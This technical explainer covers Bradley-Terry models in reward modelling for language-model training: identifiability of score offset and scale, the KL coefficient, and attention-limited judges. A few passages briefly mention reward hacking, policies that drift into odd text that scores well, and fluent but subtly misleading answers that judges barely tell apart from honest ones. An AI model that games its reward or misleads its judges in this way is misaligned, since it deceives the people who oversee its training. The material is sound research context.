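# Identifiability of Bradley-Terry scores and their use as probabilities and mixture weights

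## What is the Bradley-Terry model, and how does a reward model get its scores from it?

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that gives the probability that one item beats another in a comparison. The items may be chess players, brands of coffee or a language model's possible answers to a question. Each item has a positive number, called its strength, and the model calculates the probability from the two items' strengths. Most users start with a record of which item won each comparison and estimate the strengths by finding values that make that record most probable.

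Write p_i for the strength of item i. The whole model is one formula:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

*Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (Zermelo, 1929) introduced the Bradley-Terry model to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* explains that today's Elo chess ratings are based on the same formula. Elo points are a scaled logarithm of strength. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark of AI models, uses a scale for its rankings on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

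*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyzes a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in total. The fitted strengths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. No taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the model can still predict a preference for the third with probability 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 62%, because tasters compared both with the first two versions.

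### Strengths and scores

Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, with strengths 6, 3 and 1. Here, one response "beats" another if a judge who sees the two side by side prefers it. A beats B with probability 6/(6 + 3) = 2/3, B beats C with probability 3/4, and A beats C with probability 6/7, or about 0.86.

In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds for any three items multiply along a chain. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the converse also holds, so requiring odds to multiply in this way leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. The win probabilities for A over B and B over C therefore determine the probability for A over C, which could take any value without this requirement.

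Since odds multiply, their logarithms add, and most modern work uses the logarithm of the strength. Call r_i = ln p_i the score of item i, so that p_i = e^(r_i). Putting this into the formula, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i), gives

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r_i - r_j))) = σ(r_i - r_j)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any real number into the range between 0 and 1 and takes the value 1/2 at zero. The two forms are therefore the same model. A, B and C have scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and the difference between two scores, the reward gap, carries everything the formula needs:

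| Comparison | Odds | Reward gap | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 3/4 |
| A over C | 6 to 1 | 1.79 | 6/7 |

Adding the same constant to all three scores would leave every row of the table as it is.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard derivation, which explains why a judge sometimes prefers the weaker response. The judge perceives each response's true utility plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the probability of picking i over j is exactly σ(r_i - r_j). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead assumes that each annotator has fixed biases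 and would give a fixed answer, so chance enters only through which annotator gets the pair. The formula is the same, but a probability of 2/3 means in the first account that a single judge would pick i two thirds of the time, and in the second that two thirds of the annotator population would pick i.

To see how strengths come out of data, suppose that judges compared each pair 84 times and that the results matched the probabilities exactly. A then won 56 times against B and 72 times against C, which makes 128 wins, while B won 91 times in all and C won 33. The classical fitting method, which Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces back to Zermelo, starts from arbitrary strengths and keeps replacing each one by

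new p_i = (wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of N_ij / (p_i + p_j))

where N_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. At strengths 6, 3 and 1 the rule gives A a new strength of 128/(84/9 + 84/7) = 6, and it returns 3 for B and 1 for C. Nothing moves any more, so these strengths are a solution. So are 60, 30 and 10.

### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use this score in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model generates responses and is updated to make high-scoring ones more likely.

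A reward model is trained on comparisons, each with a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes, another AI. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline, and the other recommends telling the professor that you were busy. The label marks the apology as preferred.

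Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The network scores the two responses separately, and the two numbers meet only in the loss, the quantity that training makes small:

loss = -ln σ( r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) )

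Here the annotator chose response y_c and rejected y_r. The sigmoid of the gap is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label, so a low average loss means the network assigns those labels high probability. This is the same maximum-likelihood principle that Zermelo applied to chess results. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) calls it the standard approach to reward modelling.

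In the running example, suppose the network scores A at 1.79 and B at 1.10, a gap of 0.69, which gives A a 2/3 chance of being picked. The loss is -ln(2/3), about 0.41, if an annotator picks A, and -ln(1/3), about 1.10, if the annotator picks B. The label gives no target for either score on its own, but the next training step moves the gap to make that label more probable. The slope of the loss sets how hard the step pushes the gap. It equals one minus the probability the network gave the label, so the push is 1/3 upwards after a vote for A and 2/3 downwards after a vote for B. If two thirds of the votes go to A, the pushes cancel on average (2/3 × 1/3 against 1/3 × 2/3) and the gap stays at 0.69. If three quarters of the votes went to A, the gap would rise to 1.10, where σ gives 3/4.

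In practice, almost nobody collects dozens of votes on one pair of responses. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models went through more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. If every response had a free score of its own, training on a single vote for A would push the gap between A and B towards infinity, because the loss, -ln σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stays limited because one network produces all the scores, so training on a similar pair with the opposite label reduces it. Overfitting is still a risk, and Lambert reports that developers most often train for only one pass over the data. The network predicts each score from the text of the response, so it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

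*RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, distinguishes the scalar reward models described above from generative reward models, which write out a judgment in words. The Bradley-Terry questions concern scalar reward models.

### From scores to a policy

In RLHF the language model under training goes by the name of policy, written π(y|x): the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. Developers want a policy with a high average reward, but a policy that chases reward without restraint can drift into strange text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and maximise

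average reward - β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The first factor is the response's initial probability. The second factor is larger when the reward is higher, and a smaller β makes differences in reward matter more. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert gives the full proof. Its central step rewrites the objective for one prompt as β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula. The policy does not affect the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when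 π equals that right-hand side.

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With β = 1, the multipliers are the strengths 6, 3 and 1, and the products 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 normalize to probabilities of about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. B is the most likely response even though A has the highest score, because the reference policy rarely produces A. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are the squares 36, 9 and 1, and A becomes the most likely at 0.52, followed by B at 0.39 and C at 0.09. A real prompt has too many possible responses to compute Z(x), so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate π*.

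### Numbers that sum to one

Dividing the strengths 6, 3 and 1 by their total gives the normalised scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Applying the softmax function to the scores r_i gives the same numbers, because softmax divides each e^(r_i) by the sum of these exponentials.

Bradley recalls that he and Terry postulated strengths that "represent relative selection probabilities" and required them to sum to one. They needed this constraint to choose one set of strengths out of infinitely many, because multiplying every strength by the same number changes no win probability. Hunter imposes the same constraint for the same reason. According to Glickman, Zermelo fixed the total at 1 in his theory and at 100 in his worked chess example, a difference that doesn't affect the players' chances against each other.

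With only two items, the normalised scores are choice probabilities. A and B alone would have scores of 6/9 and 3/9, which are their chances of beating each other. Bradley describes the general model as a heuristic extension of this case. With three items, the normalised scores no longer equal the pairwise probabilities. A's normalised score is 0.6, but its chance of beating B is 0.67 and its chance of beating C is 0.86.

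Calling a number a probability implies that it can be checked against how often some event happens. Probabilities for an event are calibrated if, among the cases given probability q, the event happens in a fraction q. For example, a reward model is calibrated at 2/3 for the event "the annotator prefers the first response" if annotators prefer the first response in two thirds of the pairs to which the model assigns that probability. The event must be named, because otherwise there is nothing to count and calibration is undefined.

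Mixture weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and each is one component's share of a mixture. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes mixtures of several Bradley-Terry models, which suit a population whose groups have different tastes. Suppose 70% of judgments come from a group for whom A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1, and 30% from a group for whom the strengths are 1, 3 and 6. The chance that A beats B is then 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/4, or about 0.54. The mixture weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the groups' shares of the judgments. Dividing the first group's strengths by their sum gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which also sum to one but are the relative strengths of the responses within that group.

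The scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve as a probability distribution or as weights in an average. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives only the probability that one response beats another, and 0.6 is not A's chance of winning either of its comparisons. The formula alone therefore doesn't establish whether a score is the chance that a response is the best one, the share of people who favour it, or the weight it deserves in a vote.

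## What do comparisons leave undetermined about the offset of the scores?

The strengths 6, 3 and 1 give A, B and C the same chances against each other as the strengths 60, 30 and 10. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes it, so that unlimited data would determine it. The level of Bradley-Terry scores is not identifiable, and the proof takes one line for scores and one for strengths:

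σ((r_i + c) - (r_j + c)) = σ(r_i - r_j)

k p_i / (k p_i + k p_j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The constant c, which can be any number, is the offset. Multiplying every strength by k adds c = ln k to every score, so changing the strengths from 6, 3 and 1 to 60, 30 and 10 adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to each score. More comparisons can't distinguish the two sets of scores, because both give every possible result the same probability.

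### The comparison graph

Whether anything besides the offset is undetermined depends on which pairs the judges compare. The comparison graph has a point for each item and an edge between any two items that judges compare. It is connected if a path of edges leads from every item to every other.

If the graph of comparisons is connected, the comparisons determine the scores up to one constant added to all of them. Log-odds add along a path, so the gaps on its edges determine the gap between its ends, even if no judge compares those two items directly.

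Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n - 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n - 1 free parameters. For 100 items, 99 parameters determine 4,950 probabilities. This reduction depends on the model being right. If real judges preferred C to A, comparing A with B and B with C would not reveal it.

Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, reach the same conclusion from the curvature of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the recorded results. If each score r_i moves in proportion to some number x_i, the curvature along that direction is

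-Σ N_ij P_ij (1 - P_ij) (x_i - x_j)²

where the sum runs over pairs, N_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and P_ij is the probability that i wins. The expression is zero only if x_i = x_j for every compared pair. In a connected graph that makes all the x_i equal, so the log-likelihood is flat in exactly one direction, the offset. The factor P_ij(1 - P_ij) also shows that lopsided comparisons carry little information about the gap. It is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time.

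Two more items, D and E, have strengths 2 and 1, and judges compare them only with each other. Multiplying both strengths by 100 leaves D's chance of beating E at 2/3, but D's predicted chance of beating A rises from 2/8, or 25%, to 200/206, or 97%. This happens because the comparison graph has two disconnected parts, each with its own free constant. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of such data can rank an item in one part against an item in the other. A comparison between D and A would connect the two parts and leave one constant for all five items.

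### One free constant for each prompt

Reward-model data have this disconnected form. Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so if D and E answer a different prompt from A, B and C, no edge joins the two groups. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the resulting freedom as

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) can be any function of the prompt alone. The reward models r and r' have exactly the same training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same result as a formal proposition.

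The recorded comparisons are even more fragmented than this. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so usually nothing links one pair to another, even when both pairs answer the same prompt. Unlimited data of the usual kind would link the pairs within a prompt, because a language model can keep generating responses to it and annotators can compare any two of them. It would still never link responses to different prompts.

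A network has to output some number, so every trained reward model has a particular C(x). Its final linear layer computes r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b, where h is the network's internal state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The constant b cancels in every reward gap, so the loss does not depend on it. Training therefore leaves b at its initial value, unless the developers use weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks parameters towards zero. Any part of h that depends only on the prompt also cancels. Training can still change the weights that produce this part, because they affect the gaps too, and C(x) then shifts as a side effect. The architecture, initialisation and regularisation thus determine C(x), and two training runs can produce the same gaps but different C(x).

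A very restrictive architecture can fix the offset by assumption. Suppose a model's score had to be a fixed multiple of the response's length in words. The gaps between scores would determine the multiple, and the model would then rank responses to different prompts. But adding an arbitrary C(x) to this score would fit the labels just as well, so the ranking across prompts would come from the assumption about length. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a network's scores converge to the true reward up to an additive constant, in a framework that allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. If all the comparisons stay within prompts, the same argument controls only the gaps within each prompt, and the constant can vary between prompts.

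Eisenstein and colleagues choose C(x) deliberately, by adding a small penalty to the loss:

η × (r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))²

Here y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses and η is a small positive number. For a single pair, the penalty centres the two scores on zero without changing the gap between them, so A and B would get about 0.35 and -0.35. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has a different C(x). The penalty gives the models a common convention, but it doesn't recover missing information about quality. A pair of excellent responses to one prompt and a pair of terrible responses to another would both be centred on zero. Labels on single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", carry information about the level, and they note that reward models trained on such labels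 don't have an arbitrary C(x).

### When no finite estimate exists

Identifiability concerns what unlimited data would determine. A particular dataset can still fail to produce a finite estimate, even if its comparison graph is connected. In 1957 L. R. Ford gave the necessary and sufficient condition for a unique, finite maximum-likelihood estimate once a convention has fixed the offset. Whenever the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. Bong and Rinaldo also credit Zermelo with the result.

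An item that never loses violates the condition. Suppose A had won all 168 of its comparisons in the running example. Starting from strengths 6, 3 and 1, the classical fitting rule would give A a new strength of 168/(84/9 + 84/7), or 7.875. Every later step would raise it again, because when A is undefeated, the rule returns an average of p_A + p_B and p_A + p_C, both of which exceed p_A. The data always become slightly more probable as A's score rises, so its best score is infinite. Similarly, the best score for an item that never wins is minus infinity.

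This happens in real data. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) discusses the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in which 87 drivers competed in 36 races. Four drivers finished last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to remove them to fit a version of the model for full rankings.

Bong and Rinaldo show how to predict, before anyone collects the results, whether Ford's condition will hold. Their test uses the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the information matrix, which is larger when the comparisons connect the items tightly and smaller when the matches are lopsided. If this eigenvalue is at least 2 ln(d)/n, for d items and n comparisons, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d, which is 2% for 10,000 items.

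Reward-model data almost always fail the condition, because a response compared only once has either never lost or never won. Only the shared network keeps the scores finite. Fujii (2023) demonstrates this in *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* by training a network on pairs of handwritten digits in which the image of the larger number always won and ties were decided at random. Under that rule, the true gap between a 1 and a 2 is infinite, but the network gave images of 1 an average score of 2.83 and images of 2 an average of 6.41, a gap that corresponds to a 97% chance of winning. Fujii attributes the finite gap to ambiguous handwriting, since some images that look like a 1 are really a 7 or a 9.

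A finite score gap from a reward model therefore depends on how the network generalises across similar pairs, how long it trained, and how strongly the developers regularised it. If the network can fit every label in the dataset, even sharing parameters across pairs doesn't guarantee a finite optimum, because enlarging all the gaps keeps reducing the loss. Fang and colleagues list regularisation and Bayesian priors as the standard remedies.

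### Conventions for choosing the offset

To report a single set of scores, statisticians add a constraint that picks one offset. Three are common, and all of them give A, B and C the same gaps:

| Constraint | Scores of A, B and C | Strengths of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| C's score is zero | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Scores sum to zero | 0.83, 0.14, -0.96 | 2.29, 1.14, 0.38 |
| Strengths sum to one | -0.51, -1.20, -2.30 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

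These constraints are conventions, like measuring altitude from sea level or from a valley floor. The normalised scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contain no more information than 6, 3 and 1. But a constraint must restrict the offset. Requiring A and B to have equal scores would leave the offset free and change a gap that the data determine.

The choice of offset does affect the error bars. Wu and colleagues prove that, among linear constraints on the scores, the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance of the estimates. Using one item as the zero point means subtracting its estimated score from all the others, which adds its uncertainty to theirs. For n items, this raises the total variance by n times the reference score's variance under the sum-to-zero constraint.

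Wu and colleagues give the example of a survey from March 2020, in which 52 members of a university statistics department made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. A popular software package set the score of "Virtual Meeting" to zero because it came first in the data. Respondents had compared it only 8 times, so every other activity got a very wide confidence interval. Under the sum-to-zero constraint, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others were much narrower. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the sum-to-zero constraint. The uncertainty about the gap between any two activities is the same under both constraints, so the choice doesn't affect a user who reports gaps with their own error bars.

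A Bayesian analysis can do without a constraint, because it starts from a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about the strengths before the data arrive. Caron and Doucet give each strength an independent gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers. They then split the strengths into their total, Λ, and the normalised scores, which they write as π. After the data D arrive, the result is

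p(π, Λ | D) = p(π | D) × p(Λ)

The data update the normalised scores, but the total keeps its prior distribution. For example, if the priors for A, B and C are exponential distributions with mean 1, the total has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Both values stay the same however many comparisons are made.

The prior affects the normalised scores less as data accumulate. In the NASCAR data, P. Jones finished fourth in his only race and had a maximum-likelihood score of 2.74, which the prior pulled down to 0.11. M. Martin drove in all 36 races, and his score moved only from 0.67 to 0.79.

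### The offset among other ambiguities in reward learning

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour or the same judgments, and the undetermined offset is one case of this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues these ambiguities for tasks in which an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. A judge compares two complete runs, called trajectories, and picks one with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their total rewards. Each total discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step.

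Unlimited comparisons of this kind leave the reward function undetermined in two ways. Steps that can never occur can have any reward, and the reward function can also be changed by potential shaping, which means choosing a number Φ(s) for each state s and adding γΦ(next state) - Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. When the rewards along a trajectory are totaled, these additions cancel except for -Φ(starting state). Skalse and colleagues let judges compare trajectories with different starting states, so Φ must have the same value at all of them to leave the comparisons unchanged, and every total shifts by the same constant.

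For a language model, the starting state is the prompt and the trajectory is the response. If judges only compare responses to the same prompt, Φ can take a different value at each prompt, and -Φ(x) is the free constant C(x). Potential shaping can also move reward between the steps of a response without affecting any comparison. Comparisons of whole responses therefore determine neither the offset nor how much each word contributed to the total.

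Comparisons determine the offset if judges can also compare fragments of trajectories, including an empty fragment. An empty fragment has a total reward of zero by definition, so comparing it with another fragment measures the other fragment's total reward. Skalse and colleagues find that only the rewards for impossible steps then remain undetermined. This result requires unlimited data and judges whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If the judges never made errors, their choices would reveal only the order of the fragments, which can leave the scale of the rewards undetermined too.

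Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. The best policy under the RLHF objective meets this condition, because adding C(x) to the scores for a prompt multiplies exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. In the running example, strengths of 60, 30 and 10 produce the same policy as 6, 3 and 1. Changing C(x) also doesn't affect which of several responses to one prompt scores highest, but it can change which responses pass a single quality threshold for all prompts.

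## Is the scale of the scores undetermined too?

Comparisons determine the scale of Bradley-Terry scores, although people sometimes say they determine the scores only "up to offset and scale". Doubling the scores squares the strengths, from 6, 3 and 1 to 36, 9 and 1, and raises A's chance of beating B from 2/3 to 36/45, or 4/5. Multiplying all the strengths by the same factor leaves these chances unchanged, but that only adds a constant to every score, which is the offset again.

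| Change | Scores of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Strengths times ten | 4.09, 3.40, 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Scores times two | 3.58, 2.20, 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The sigmoid fixes the scale of the scores. Solving P = σ(gap) for the gap gives ln(P/(1 - P)), so if A beats B in two thirds of unlimited comparisons, the gap must be ln 2. In Elo ratings, the same gap is about 120 points, but Elo uses a different function to turn points into probabilities, so the probability is still two thirds.

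### Utility and temperature

The free scale belongs to the utilities behind the scores. In the random-error account of the model, the temperature T sets the size of the judge's errors, and the probability that i beats j is

σ((u_i - u_j) / T)

where u_i is the utility of response i. Multiplying every utility and T by the same factor changes nothing, so comparisons determine only u/T, which is the score. The gap of 0.69 between A and B could come from a utility difference of 0.69 and a temperature of 1, or from a difference of 69 and a temperature of 100. A gap can therefore be large because the difference matters a lot or because the judges are very consistent. Temperature scaling, a common repair for a model's probabilities, rescales the scores to match observed choices and so can't separate these explanations either.

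*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example with simulated judges. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap, so a judge who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 does so only 75% of the time at T = 2. In the running example, doubling T would replace the strengths with their square roots and change the normalised scores from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, although the responses would be no better or worse. If these scores are used as weights in a vote or a merged model, the weights therefore depend partly on the judges' temperature.

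Judges can agree as consistently about a trivial difference as about an important one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Judges would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two pairs similar, very large score gaps.

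Most work assumes a temperature. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models many kinds of human feedback, from comparisons to switching off a robot, with a coefficient, equal to 1/T, for how rational the person is. Developers typically use one constant coefficient for all annotators and comparisons, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). But the temperature may well differ between prompts, since some questions are harder to judge. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that multiplying the utilities and the noise for a single prompt by the same factor leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. Each prompt can therefore have its own free utility scale, as well as its own free constant C(x).

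Comparisons can still show how consistent two judges are relative to each other. If both have the same utilities, but one picks A over B two thirds of the time and the other four fifths of the time, then the second judge's temperature is half the first's, though neither temperature is identifiable on its own.

### A weak test of the sigmoid

The scale of the scores is fixed only if the sigmoid is the right link function, the function that turns gaps into probabilities. The main alternative is the Thurstone model, which assumes normally distributed errors and replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. Either function can fit any win probability for a single pair, but a third item makes it possible to test them. Suppose A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 3/4:

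- With the logistic link, A beats C with probability 6/7, or 0.857, as in the running example.
- With the normal link, the gaps are 0.431 and 0.674, which add up to 1.105, so A beats C with probability Φ(1.105), or about 0.865.

In 84 comparisons between A and C, the logistic link predicts 72.0 wins for A and the normal link predicts 72.7. Even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 7,000 comparisons of A with C. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

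The predictions differ more for lopsided comparisons. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C should beat A about once in 362 comparisons under the logistic link and once in 2,000 under the normal link. Reward-model data almost never contain enough repeated votes to measure such rare events. The test also can't determine the temperature, because changing T multiplies every gap by the same factor and the gaps still add up.

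One theoretical argument for the exponential form behind the sigmoid starts from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on which others are available. But Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that this argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the gap in scores satisfies IIA.

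### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

In RLHF, developers also choose the KL coefficient β, which can compensate for the scale of the rewards. The best policy depends on the scores only through r(x, y)/β, so multiplying every score and β by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Pitis concludes that tuning both the scale and β is redundant, and that a search over their ratio covers every case. (Pitis writes β for an inverse temperature, which is 1 divided by the KL coefficient used here.) In the running example, doubling the scores and keeping β at 1 gives the same policy as keeping the original scores and halving β to 0.5.

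A value of β therefore means little unless we know the reward scale. Suppose a developer keeps β = 1 but collects new labels from judges with twice the temperature. The scores halve, and the best policy now produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.18, 0.38 and 0.44. C becomes the most likely response even though it is the worst, because the smaller scores no longer outweigh its high probability under the reference policy.

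Adjusting β can correct for a temperature that is the same everywhere, but not for one that varies between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all policies by average reward in the same way exactly when

r_1(x, y) = a × r_2(x, y) + b(x)

for a single positive number a. The constant b(x) can vary between prompts, but a can't. Developers therefore don't need an absolute unit of utility, but they do need to know how large the gaps on one prompt are relative to those on another. This matters because training can improve some responses at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

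### When attention varies between comparisons

The temperature can also vary between pairs of responses to the same prompt, because some differences are harder to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a judge picks i over j as

η_ij + a_ij (u_i - u_j)

The attention multiplier a_ij is larger when the judge notices more of the relevant difference. The default η_ij covers tendencies unrelated to quality, such as favouring the response shown first. If there are no defaults and every pair gets the same attention, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with a = 1/T.

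According to Xing, some set of scores can fit if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. The running example meets this condition, because going from A to B to C and back to A gives ln 2 + ln 3 - ln 6 = 0. When attention varies, the sum usually isn't zero.

For example, suppose a good, a middling and a bad response have utilities 2, 1 and 0. Judges easily notice the bad response's flaws when they compare it with the middling one, but they notice little in the other two comparisons. The good response beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the middling one beats the bad one 88% of the time. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0 rather than zero, so no scores fit them exactly. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons would give the good, middling and bad responses scores of about 0.98, 1.11 and 0. It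 would rank the middling response first, even though most judges chose the better response in every pair.

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on chatbots' answers. In 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models, the part of the log-odds that no scores could fit made up 4.2% of the log-odds' weighted squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely produce a share this large (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, at about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison after correcting for noise, and the evidence for it weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win. Varying attention is only one possible cause, since pooling votes from different users and prompts can also create cycles.

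Passing the cycle test doesn't show that the scores measure quality. If judges consistently like a certain format, every response in that format gets a bonus, and the Bradley-Terry model simply includes it in the score. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any utilities at all can explain a given set of win probabilities. Even without defaults, any utilities that put each compared pair in the observed order will do, as long as the attention multipliers are free. A's 2/3 chance of beating B has at least three explanations:

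| Explanation | Utility gap | Attention | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and judges notice | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to notice | 6.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A is no better, but judges like its format | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

More votes or a larger reward model can't distinguish these cases, because each vote has the same probability in all three. Xing is most concerned about hidden differences, since a fluent but subtly misleading answer can appear nearly tied with an honest one. When attention is low, it also takes more votes to learn even which response is better. The number required grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

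### What could fix the utility scale

Fixing the utility scale takes information beyond the choices themselves, and every source of it requires assumptions.

If a judge's temperature T is known, multiplying the scores by T gives the utilities. But measuring T requires pairs whose true gap is known. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters set the angles, the data show directly how strongly each person's choices responded to a given gap, which varied by a factor of six between people. Using such a measurement for language models would mean assuming that people are as consistent when they judge responses as when they judge angles. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each label, and give suspicious labels a higher temperature. This made the trained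 models choose biased answers less often, but the temperatures come from a formula tuned on validation data, so they don't measure the judges' noise.

Ratings from one to five fix a scale if the steps are equal and everyone uses the ratings the same way. Whitfill and Slocum doubt this, because a rating of 5 doesn't mean "five times as good" as a rating of 1. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" have the same problem, since someone must assign a number to each.

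Khorasani and colleagues use 1, 2, 3 and so on by default, multiplied by a fixed coefficient. They subtract the resulting margin from the reward gap and divide by the prompt's noise scale q:

(gap - margin) / q

They prove under what conditions known values of this quotient would determine q. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Adding the quotients for A over B and B over C and subtracting the one for A over C cancels the unknown gaps and leaves (3 - 1 - 1)/q, or 1/q. If the margin for A over C were 2, everything would cancel and q would remain undetermined. A single comparison can never determine q, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses.

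Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one network to predict q from features of the prompt, and fix the geometric mean of q at one. They don't claim that the network recovers the annotators' true noise. Their best policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts. This result doesn't show that the predicted scales are right, because the method also added margins and corrected for response length.

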